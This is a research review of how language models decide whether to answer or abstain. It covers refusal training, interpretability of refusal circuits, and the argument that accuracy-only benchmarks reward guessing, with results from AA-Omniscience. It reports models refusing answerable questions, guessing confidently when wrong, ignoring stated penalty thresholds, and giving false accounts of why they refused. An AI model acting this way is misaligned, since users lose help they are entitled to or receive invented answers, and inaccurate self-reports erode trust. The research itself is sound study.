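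Cleaner labels do not remove the trade-off between errors and needless refusals. An and colleagues kept the training set at 20,000 examples and varied the share of examples whose target was an answer. As that share rose, the model gave more right answers and also more wrong ones. They conclude that this kind of fine-tuning can't eliminate both problems at once.

### Choosing refusals without an answer key

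An internal signal already predicts many of a model's errors, so it might be able to replace the answer key. Zhang and colleagues partly tested this in 2023 by sampling ten answers per question and labelling as "unsure" the half of the questions whose answers disagreed most. This generally worked slightly better than labelling by correctness, but they still trained the model on correct answers from the key.

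Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, removed the key altogether and needed only one answer per question. Before any training, the model answers each question, and its confidence is the average log probability of the tokens in its answer:

confidence = (1 ÷ number of tokens) × Σ log(probability of each token given the text before it)

They ranked the training questions by this number. The target was "I'm not sure" for questions below a chosen threshold and the model's own answer, right or wrong, for questions above it.

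The experiments used six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions from two factual datasets. No person, place or other entity appeared in both the training and the test questions. The signal separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.73 and 0.86. The experiments then compared the new method with the standard recipe, which chooses refusals by whether the model's answers are correct, with both methods answering roughly the same share of questions. A model from a third family graded the answers.

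| Model | Wrong answers before training | Wrong answers, refusals chosen by answer key | Wrong answers, refusals chosen by confidence | Questions answered, refusals chosen by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 40.0% | 38.5% | 19% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.4% | 21.1% | 17.1% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.5% | 14.9% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 75.9% | 31.6% | 28.6% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 66.0% | 21.8% | 18.5% | 9% |
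| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 20.8% | 17.9% | 19% |

The error rates cover only the questions that each model answered. Asaria and colleagues found no statistically detectable difference between the two methods on any of the six models. With 700 test questions and such low answering rates, they could easily have missed a modest difference, and they call for a formal test of equivalence.

Both methods reached low error rates by declining many questions, so the last column matters as much as the error rates. After training, Llama-3.1-8B answered 38% of the questions and got 84% of those right. That is about 32% of all questions, compared with about 55% before training. The smallest Qwen model declined 92% of the questions.

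The method is useful for testing whether a model's words can follow what it knows, because no one told the model which answers were true. Its refusals therefore can't come from learning which errors a grader would catch. They must come from something that goes with low confidence, but that may be just how obscure a name looks. Errors were two to three times as common for the least popular entities as for the most popular, so a model that learned to refuse obscure names would do well under either method. The comparison can't show whether the model is doing this or reporting its own uncertainty.

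The method also misses any error that its signal misses. Asaria and colleagues found that 36% of all items were wrong answers given too confidently for the signal to flag. (None of the models in the table answered enough questions to make that many errors, so the figure must come from a looser threshold.) These wrong answers remain as training targets, so training reinforces the model's most confident mistakes.

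### A default refusal and what switches it off

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced what leads Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, to answer or decline a question. They built a more interpretable stand-in for parts of the network, made up of features, patterns of activity that each tend to correspond to a recognizable concept. They then followed which features strengthened or weakened others on a single prompt.

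One group of features promotes responses such as "I can't answer that". The ordinary format of a conversation between a user and an assistant is enough to activate them, so the model declines by default. Other features respond to familiar people and things and suppress the first group. When asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the model answers "Basketball" because those features suppress the default. If the question is instead about Michael Batkin, an invented name, nothing suppresses the default, and the model responds that it can't answer.

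The researchers tested this account by artificially activating the "known answer" features on the question about Batkin. The model then named a sport instead of declining to answer.

The circuit can also misfire when no one intervenes on it. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper he did not write. This probably happened because his name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, but the model could not recall any of his papers and produced a plausible title instead. The circuit partly uses recognition of a name as a stand-in for knowledge of the requested fact.

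This account fits Schulman's argument well. Predicting the next token of ordinary text gives a model little reason to decline a question, so the default of declining presumably comes from fine-tuning, and when it is overridden depends on the training examples. The account also fits An and colleagues' finding that Qwen3-8B, after their training, declined 94.5% of questions about made-up entities but only 67.6% of questions that rest on a false claim about real things. They attribute the gap to familiar subjects creating an illusion of knowledge. However, the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from a small number of prompts, and the researchers said their methods gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

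Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a similar direction across different reasons for declining to answer. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in only one detail, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist. They then took the difference between the average hidden states for the two groups of questions, as Kumaran and colleagues had done for confidence. Adding this direction in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model decline more often, and subtracting it made the model decline less often.

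They did the same for ambiguous questions and for harmful requests. The direction for each reason also affected refusals for the other two, so the three directions share a component. If declining is partly one behaviour with several triggers, training a model on one trigger could also change how it responds to the others, which could be helpful or harmful.

### Changing behaviour without changing detection

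If a model can already detect when it should decline to answer, a little training might be enough to make it decline. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) tested this by training on a single problem. It used Qwen3 reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer.

The problem is to find the cost of a 36-minute call from a payphone whose rate drops to 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute, but the rate for the first sixteen minutes is not given. A typical model identifies the missing rate in its reasoning, then assumes one and gives an exact price.

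Li and Gu made a frozen copy of the model and gave it a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question is answerable and abstain if it is not. The original model, without the instruction, wrote 32 attempts at a problem. At each token of each attempt, they compared the two models' next-token probabilities and adjusted the original to bring its probabilities closer to the copy's. They repeated this ten times. The training used no correct answers and no label marking the problem as unanswerable.

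They then tested Qwen3-4B on 744 new questions from mathematics, history and science.

| | Unanswerable questions declined | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Instruction to abstain, no training | 74.8% | 90.3% | 0.6% |
| Same training on 1,120 problems | 76.7% | 90.0% | 0.9% |
| Training on the payphone problem | 86.1% | 87.1% | 3.2% |

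When Li and Gu restored the missing sentence about the initial rate and trained on that version, the model declined only 45.8% of unanswerable questions, about the same as before training. The payphone problem therefore had to be missing information for the training to work. Five short problems with no numbers, each missing needed information, worked nearly as well as the payphone problem on average. The effect depended on model size, and in the smallest model tested, with 1.7 billion parameters, training on the single problem worked less well than giving the instruction.

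To test whether the training had improved detection, Li and Gu trained linear probes on the original model's hidden states to tell solvable problems from unsolvable ones. The probes had an average AUROC of 0.957 on the original model and 0.955 when applied without adjustment to the trained model. The original model's hidden states already contained this information, and training barely changed how they encoded it.

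Training changed what the model did when it detected that a question was unanswerable. A judge model read only the written working to identify cases where the model had explicitly noticed the problem. Before training, the model noticed it on nearly four in five unanswerable questions, but still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. After training, it did so in 4.5% of the cases where it noticed the problem. The probes and the written working support the same conclusion, which makes this one of the clearest cases of training that connects a model's response to something it had already detected.

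The copy with the instruction can pass on only what the model can already do when told it may abstain. Li and Gu say the method won't help with factual errors that neither the model's hidden states nor the instructed copy detects.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that ordinary fine-tuning is also sensitive to small changes. They estimated which training examples most influenced abstention, then replaced the responses in those examples, 2.5% of the data, with refusals. In four open models, this consistently raised the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined to answer, and by much more than rewriting random examples did. Removing the same examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects.

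### Missing premises are not missing knowledge

Any careful reader can see from the text that the payphone problem lacks a premise. A question about who won an obscure award is complete and has one right answer, and a model that can't answer it lacks only the knowledge. Spotting missing premises is therefore poor evidence that a model can recognize gaps in its own knowledge, even if both lead to the response "I don't know".

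Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested the two abilities separately on 18 models. Each model could answer, report that the question was ambiguous or incomplete, or report that the question was answerable but beyond its abilities. An answerable question counted as beyond a model's abilities if that model failed to answer it correctly. The researchers scored each kind of report with F1, a measure from 0 to 100% that is high only if the model catches most of the relevant cases and raises few false alarms.

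On questions that require factual knowledge, Qwen3-8B scored 69.8% for recognizing faulty questions and 4.0% for recognizing its own limits. Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model, scored 72.0% and 29.0%. Claude Sonnet 4 had a much smaller gap, with scores of 74.2% and 67.4%, but all 18 models scored higher for recognizing faulty questions than for recognizing their own limits on these tasks.

Training a model to reason at length can make it worse at recognizing its limits. On hard mathematics, the ordinary version of the largest Qwen3 model scored 78.9% for accuracy and 84.8% for recognizing its limits, while the reasoning version scored 80.0% for accuracy and zero for recognizing its limits. Ren and colleagues suggest that such models learn to treat every problem as solvable, and so attribute their failures to the question.

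Li and Gu observed the same confusion in reverse. As they continued training on their single problem, their models began to decline hard science questions that were complete, apparently because a gap in the model's knowledge resembled a missing premise in the question.

### Refusals set off by the prompt

Some refusals may have little to do with either kind of gap. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025, revised 2026), Ling, Liu and colleagues gave three commercial models logic problems. Each problem listed some facts and a conclusion, and the model had to say whether the conclusion was true or false. They then added "Unknown" as a third option, although every problem had a definite answer.

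Adding "Unknown" as an answer option lowered accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it for 34.5% of the problems. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model's output described the word as a placeholder for uncertainty. On multiple-choice questions with four possible answers, adding "Unknown" changed very little.

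Ling and colleagues argue that the models could have solved many of the problems on which they chose "Unknown". When the researchers removed that option, the models got about 66% of these problems right. Guessing would get 50%, so if a model solves some of the problems and guesses on the rest, a score of 66% means that it solves only about a third of them. Without the "Unknown" option, the models averaged 79% on the full set of problems, so the ones they had declined were harder than usual for them. The models also chose "Unknown" much more often when it was the correct answer.

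The extra option seems to make models decline more readily, though uncertainty still influences which problems they decline. If so, the rate at which a model says "I don't know" depends heavily on the format of the question, and a rise in that rate after training may partly mean that the model has learned to choose the option when it is offered. These were logic problems, so the effect could be smaller or larger for factual recall.

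The models' explanations of their refusals were less reliable than the refusals themselves. Ling and colleagues asked the models whether they had chosen "Unknown" because they could not solve the problem or because the problem had no answer. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the models gave the second reason, which was always wrong.

The researchers trace the effect mainly to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In Google's Gemma family, the small instruction-tuned models chose "Unknown" more often than their pretrained versions, and the gap largely closed in the biggest models. Ling and colleagues suspect that the training examples are partly responsible. Refusals often have the same wording whether a question has no answer or is too hard for the model, so training on them does little to teach the model the difference.

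## The argument that accuracy-only grading rewards guessing

Researchers have known since at least 2023 how to train a model to decline questions, yet commercial models still guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute much of this guessing to how the field grades its models. They revised the argument for *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the four authors did the work at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, is at Georgia Tech. They prove that pretraining produces errors, and they use incentives to try to explain why later training leaves so many of those errors in place.

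### Why pretraining leaves errors

False statements in the training text can cause false answers, so the proof excludes this cause by assuming the text has no errors. It divides a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, which include "I don't know", and errors, E. The model's generation error is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

The proof compares generating text with sorting it into valid and invalid. Half of the texts to sort come from the training distribution, so they are valid, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random. The language model itself does the sorting. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Then

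generation error ≥ 2 × sorting error − |V|/|E| − δ

Each false text makes up 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test. If the model wrongly accepts one, it generates that text with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. If the model wrongly rejects valid texts that make up 10% of the training distribution, those texts make up 5% of the sorting test. A calibrated model also places about 10% of its own probability below the cutoff. Valid texts below the cutoff account for only a little of that, at most 1/|E| each, and the rest goes to errors.

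The last term, δ, is the gap between the probability the model places above the cutoff and the share of the training distribution that lies there. It measures a weak form of calibration. If the gap were large, scaling the probabilities above the cutoff by a common factor would reduce the pretraining loss, so pretraining tends to close the gap.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training data, nothing there favors one date over another, so the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. Since the right date makes up half of the sorting test, the sorting error is one half. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, and the actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.7%.

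Kalai and colleagues estimate how often such questions come up using the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears with an answer exactly once. This draws on Alan Turing's idea that, in a random sample, the share of items seen only once approximates the chance that the next item will be new. So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training data, about 20% of further birthday questions will be about people whose birthdays are not in the data, and a pretrained model should invent an answer to about that many.

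The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs a calibrated learner that memorizes every fact it has seen, even once, and errs only on unseen ones. Its error rate nearly matches the bound, so the bound doesn't imply that models invent the facts they have seen once. When asked for a birthday it hasn't seen, this learner abstains exactly as often as the training distribution does for that question, and otherwise picks a date at random. Adding "I don't know" to the training text therefore doesn't solve the problem, because a calibrated model copies how often people abstain but doesn't direct those abstentions to the gaps in its own knowledge.

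With a probability of at least 99%, the full bound for a training set of N examples is

generation error ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The term with N matters more. With a million examples it is 12 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees an error rate of only about 8%. With a billion examples it shrinks to half a point, and the guarantee rises to 19%.

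### What the proof assumes

The singleton result assumes that each fact is random, so that no other fact helps to predict it, and that there is only one way to write it. It also assumes that questions come up as often in use as in training, which Kalai and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They expect real error rates to be higher where the training text contains falsehoods, where a fact has several wordings, or where the questions differ from those in training. Error rates may be lower where facts are not random, because a model can often use related facts to narrow down the answer.

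A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Books and articles usually appear many times in training text, since authors publicize them, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors come from the model, because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. They think models miscount letters for a similar reason, since models process tokens, which don't show how words are spelled.

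The theorem is consistent with a model that always responds "I don't know" and so never invents anything. Vempala (2025) raises this apparent counterexample in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the work, and answers it with the calibration term, δ. Such a model gives all its probability to one rare response, so it is badly calibrated, δ is large and the bound guarantees nothing. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common view that hallucinations are inevitable, which they say holds only for base models, those straight from pretraining. A system with a database of questions and answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would make no errors.

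The bound also depends on sampling. Suppose that in the training distribution, 10% of responses to a certain kind of birthday question are "I don't know". For a birthday not seen in training, the learner in the proof gives "I don't know" a probability of 10% and each date about 0.25%. Sampling from these probabilities produces an invented date 90% of the time, but always choosing the most likely complete response produces "I don't know" every time. So the theorem is compatible with a pretrained model whose probabilities clearly indicate which questions it can't answer.

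### When a guess pays

Later training could in principle remove these errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring works against this. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and an error costs L points. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores on average

*p* − L(1 − *p*)

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than L/(1 + L).

| Penalty for an error (L) | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Average score for an answer with a 60% chance of being right |
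|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 |

The first row is accuracy-only grading, where any guess with some chance of being right, even a birthday picked at random, has a higher expected score than "I don't know". This is true whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, including for models that can search the web when the search turns up nothing conclusive.

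An examiner can create the same incentives by rewarding abstention instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer scores 1, an error 0 and an abstention *t*, answering has the higher expected score when *p*, the probability of being correct, is above *t*. A penalty of 3 for errors therefore sets the same threshold as 75% credit for abstaining.

### Two OpenAI models under two scoring rules

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The last two rows of the table show scores per question, calculated from the summary's figures with and without a penalty for wrong answers.

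| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Score at L = 0 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Score at L = 1 | −0.04 | −0.51 |

The older model, o4-mini, is two points more accurate but makes nearly three times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.05 per error would reverse the ranking. With a penalty of L = 1, both models score below zero, so both would have done better by declining every question, although neither was told about a penalty.

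Kalai and colleagues later reran the comparison, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini. With no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. When they told both models never to abstain, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, which shows that o4-mini's earlier lead came entirely from guessing more often.

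The rerun also shows roughly how selective GPT-5-mini's abstentions were. When it had to guess, it answered another 61.7% of the questions, and its share of right answers rose by 5.8 points while its share of wrong answers rose by 55.9. If its other answers stayed about the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had declined, compared with 43% of those it had chosen to answer. So it would have got most of the declined questions wrong, though this could reflect how hard those questions are in general rather than the model's ability to recognise what it doesn't know.

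The same comparison is evidence against a strong version of the incentive argument. OpenAI released a model that declined to answer half the questions and had lower accuracy than its predecessor, even though accuracy-only tests may discourage such a release.

### How common accuracy-only grading is

Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards, as they stood in mid-2025. The benchmarks included multiple-choice science questions (GPQA), competition mathematics (MATH), software repairs (SWE-bench) and very hard academic questions (Humanity's Last Exam). Nine of the ten grade each response as either right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know".

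The exception is WildBench, which has a language model rate responses to real users' requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" could score below an invented answer.

Humanity's Last Exam reports calibration error alongside accuracy, but this doesn't fix the incentive to guess. A model that invents a wrong answer to every question has no calibration error if it gives each answer 0% confidence, while a model that gives 0% confidence to answers that are all correct has the largest error possible.

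Ten benchmarks are a small sample, though Kalai and colleagues chose them for their influence. HELM, the source of one of the leaderboards, contains hundreds of other tests, some of which accept "I don't know" as an answer. The survey is good evidence of what the best-known tests rewarded, but weaker evidence that this grading causes models to guess, since it doesn't measure how much the scores influence how any model is trained or selected.

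Human preferences could also encourage guessing. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), human raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models trained on their judgements learn the same preference. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to guess. Training rewards can also penalize overconfidence directly, however the public benchmarks are graded.

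### Stating the scoring rule in the question

Test designers have long known that penalties for wrong answers discourage guessing, and some school examinations use them. Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should also include its scoring rule, which they call an open rubric. They want open rubrics in the main benchmarks because they expect a few separate hallucination tests to have little influence while many other tests reward guessing.

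They argue that nobody can agree on one correct penalty for wrong answers, because an invented meaning for an acronym does little harm, while an invented weight limit for an elevator could kill someone. If the penalty is hidden, a model that abstains often scores best under some values, and one that rarely abstains scores best under others. If models are told the penalty, a single model could score best under every value by adjusting how often it abstains.

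To see whether open rubrics would encourage developers to reduce errors, they tested a simple remedy, a consistency check, on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions. A model answers each question twice, independently, and then judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. They ran the check on four leading models in February 2026. (*Nature* lists one as GPT-5, but the code's notes, *Reproducing the experiments*, list it as GPT-5.2.) Each table cell shows the average score without the check, then with it.

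| Model | Closed rubric, L = 0 | Closed rubric, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

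The check reduced accuracy for all four models under a closed rubric with no penalty, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject it. Under an open rubric, it raised every score. Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently reward developers for adopting the check.

The table supports a narrower conclusion. At L = 1 the check helped under the closed rubric too, and usually by more, so a penalty alone is enough to make it worthwhile. The open rubric changes the result only at L = 0, and there the researchers also changed the procedure. Because the prompt told the models never to abstain, the check picked the better of two inconsistent answers instead of replacing them with "I don't know". The small gains in that column show that a second attempt helps a little, but they aren't evidence that abstaining no longer lowers accuracy.

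Stating the rule did improve the models' own decisions. Without the check, telling the models about the penalty raised GPT-5's score at L = 1 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at L = 3 and L = 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so always abstaining would have beaten them. A negative score at L = 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right, although the prompt had told it to abstain below 75%.

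### Whether models could report uncertainty if asked

Under accuracy-only grading, a model that could perfectly predict its own errors would guess as often as one that could not predict them at all. The grading can therefore explain why models keep guessing, but it doesn't show that they could report their uncertainty under a better rule. Researchers can only test that by changing the rule and checking which questions the model declines to answer.

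Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, breaks compliance with an open rubric into three requirements. The model must treat abstention as an available response, compare the stated threshold with a probability of being right, and have a usable estimate of that probability. A rise in abstention shows only that the model meets the first requirement.

Moon tested this with Kalai and colleagues' wording on 12 versions of four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models abstain more, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

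The decisions on single questions were also inconsistent. A model whose confidence in its answer stays fixed should not decline at a low threshold and then answer at a higher one, but one version did this on up to 40% of the questions.

Poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the models also failed to apply the threshold when Moon gave them the probability that their answer was correct. The prompt showed the model its own earlier answer, that probability and the scoring rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037 on a scale where 1 means following the rule exactly and 0 means ignoring the threshold.

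Moon then took the decision whether to answer away from the models and applied the threshold to each model's recalibrated P(True) for its own answer. This guarantees that a higher threshold never leads to more answers. The method clearly beat the "I abstain" instruction at a threshold of 50%, but the recalibration used correct answers to test questions. When Moon recalibrated on a different set of trivia questions, the method did worse than the instruction at 75%. P(True) contained useful information, but extracting it depended on having an answer key for similar questions.

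Larger models respond better to stated thresholds. Kalai and colleagues found that their four models abstained more as the threshold rose, "in all cases but one". Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B also abstained more as the threshold in its instructions rose, and more often on questions where its confidence, measured beforehand, was low. When the instructions gave no threshold, it tended to abstain only if its confidence was below about 39%. According to Moon's account of the same work, GPT-4o followed thresholds loosely, abstaining on 47% of questions when told to answer if its confidence was above 10%.

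Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, reached a more negative result with ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They varied the penalty stated in the prompt from 0.1 to 100 points per error. At a penalty of 100, answering is better than abstaining only when the model is more than 99% sure. On Humanity's Last Exam and other tests, the models hardly abstained more as the penalty rose, and their stated confidence hardly changed. Adding an instruction to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

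Wang and colleagues argue that the models had the information but did not use it. To support this, they applied the correct threshold to each model's stated confidence afterwards. On Humanity's Last Exam, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score at high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale that adjusts for the size of the penalty.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because all ten models still scored below zero. A rule that declined every question, regardless of the models' confidence, would have done better. When most answers are wrong and errors are heavily penalized, nearly any method that abstains more will improve the score. Several of the models were also badly overconfident. GPT-4.1-mini's average stated confidence was 91%, and its calibration error was 0.84. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the models' decisions might follow an internal probability that their stated confidence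 doesn't reflect.

It isn't clear why these models ignored the stakes while the models Kalai and colleagues tested responded to them. The difference in prompts may not explain it. Kalai and colleagues' rubric states the threshold, whereas a model given only a penalty has to work it out, but in a small comparison they found similar results when the prompt gave a penalty instead. The questions also differed. SimpleQA asks for obscure facts, while Humanity's Last Exam often requires long reasoning, in which a model may find it harder to detect its own errors.

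These experiments show that the larger models can adjust when they abstain to fit a stated rule, though far from accurately. Changing the grading would remove a reason to guess, but it would not give a model an estimate of its chance of being right if it lacks one, or teach it to use the estimate it has.

### Objections to open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold. For example, someone who asks about a drug dose doesn't specify a nine-point penalty for a wrong answer. A closed rubric, which doesn't tell the model the penalty, is closer to ordinary use in this respect. If its penalties were suited to each question, it could also test whether a model recognizes which errors are serious. Kalai and colleagues consider such penalties difficult to assign, and defend open rubrics as a rule that everyone can apply in the same way.

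The concession matters because a model could learn to obey stated thresholds and still guess whenever the prompt contains none. Instructions alone can greatly change a model's behaviour, as when GPT-5-mini's rate of declining questions fell from 63% to 1.5% after it was told never to abstain. A good score on open-rubric tests would show that a developer can control how often a model abstains. Measuring how the model behaves with an ordinary user would take a separate test. A public ranking that penalizes errors without announcing the penalty in each question comes closer to such a test.

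Some critics of the approach expect better models to make it unnecessary, since a model that is always right never invents anything. OpenAI replies that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions cannot be answered. It also argues that a model can need less ability to recognize its limits than to answer correctly. A small model with no Māori can respond "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while a model with some Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. However, Moon's small models could not reliably make the right decision even when given a probability.

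The three categories of right, wrong and abstained are also crude. The proof counts a biography with forty true statements and two false ones as an error. A careful person who is unsure of a date might answer "sometime in autumn", which is neither a bluff nor a refusal. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues suggest a test they call behavioural calibration, which judges whether a model gives the most useful response that meets the stated threshold, without requiring it to state a probability. An examiner can check this by comparing accuracy and error rates at different thresholds, but only on questions with known answers.

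## What commercial models did when a ranking penalised wrong answers

AA-Omniscience is a public ranking that subtracts points for wrong answers without telling the models how large the penalty is. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes comparisons, launched it in November 2025, two months after Kalai and colleagues' preprint. The announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), attributes guessing to accuracy-only grading, as the preprint did. The company has since tested most of the leading commercial models, so its results are a year-long record of how often those models guessed.

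### Questions and grading

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, used GPT-5 to write 6,000 questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities, and each has a short, exact answer. One asks which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in *Loveless v. Diehl*, a case the Arkansas Supreme Court decided in 1963, and the answer is Faulkner County. The researchers tested the questions on models from several laboratories to make sure the final set was hard, so models make far more errors on it than they would on everyday questions.

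The models can't search the web. The prompt instructs the model to give only the answer and to say clearly if it doesn't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This instruction falls between the open and closed rubrics that Kalai and colleagues compared, because it indicates that an error is worse than an abstention but not how much worse.

Another language model then grades each response as correct, incorrect, partly correct or not attempted. "Partly correct" covers accurate answers at the wrong level of detail. A hedged guess counts as not attempted. For example, one question is about who first proposed the "fake barns" thought experiment in philosophy, and the right answer is Carl Ginet. A response that disclaims any knowledge but suggests Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet gets no credit for including Ginet and no penalty for including Goldman.

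### Net score and hallucination rate

Artificial Analysis publishes each model's accuracy, meaning its correct answers as a share of all questions, and two other measures:

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (all questions − correct)

The net score runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as many points as a right one adds, so guessing raises the expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be right.

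The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, though many readers take it for the share of all answers that are wrong. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard showed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20, which implies a hallucination rate of 86%. Out of 100 questions, the model answered 57 correctly and about 37 wrongly, for a net score of 57 − 37 = 20, and it declined or partly answered the other 6. The 37 wrong answers are 86% of the 43 responses that were not correct, so when GPT-5.5 lacked the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of declining.

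The rate does not measure how much a model knows, so a low rate alone proves little. A program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in September 2026, at 1%.

In the first round of tests, only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, and a model that declined every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81% against Grok 4's 64%, which put its net score about ten points lower. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a net score of 4.8, although its accuracy was lower, at 36%. Larger models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

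### From Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro

Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead soon after the launch, although it guessed at almost every question it could not answer. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave its net score as 13 and attributed this mainly to its accuracy. Aigazine, a news site, put its hallucination rate at around 88%. Artificial Analysis later listed the same model with a net score of 16 and a hallucination rate of 91%, so differences of a few points between figures from different dates mean little.

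Gemini 3.1 Pro, its successor, had a rate of 50% at almost the same accuracy. The figures here show how many of the 6,000 questions fell into each group for Google's two models and three of OpenAI's, calculated from the exact percentages in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* data from March 2026. The words in brackets are settings for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
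|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | 3,354 | 2,406 | 240 | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,315 | 1,339 | 1,346 | 50% | 33 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2,439 | 2,924 | 637 | 82% | −8 |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | 2,255 | 1,922 | 1,823 | 51% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | 2,628 | 2,688 | 684 | 80% | −1 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro declined or partly answered 1,106 more questions than Gemini 3 Pro did, but it had only 39 fewer right answers. Gemini 3 Pro was right on 58% of the questions it answered, so declining 1,106 of them at random would have removed about 640 right answers. If the two models knew the same facts, Gemini 3.1 Pro would have got only about 4% of the extra questions right, which means its new abstentions were highly selective.

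But the two models probably don't know the same facts. If Gemini 3.1 Pro knows more, it may have declined many questions that it could have answered, while its new knowledge made up for the lost right answers. If it would have got 60% of the questions right by answering them all, it would have been right on about 285 of the 1,346 questions it declined or partly answered, or about a fifth.

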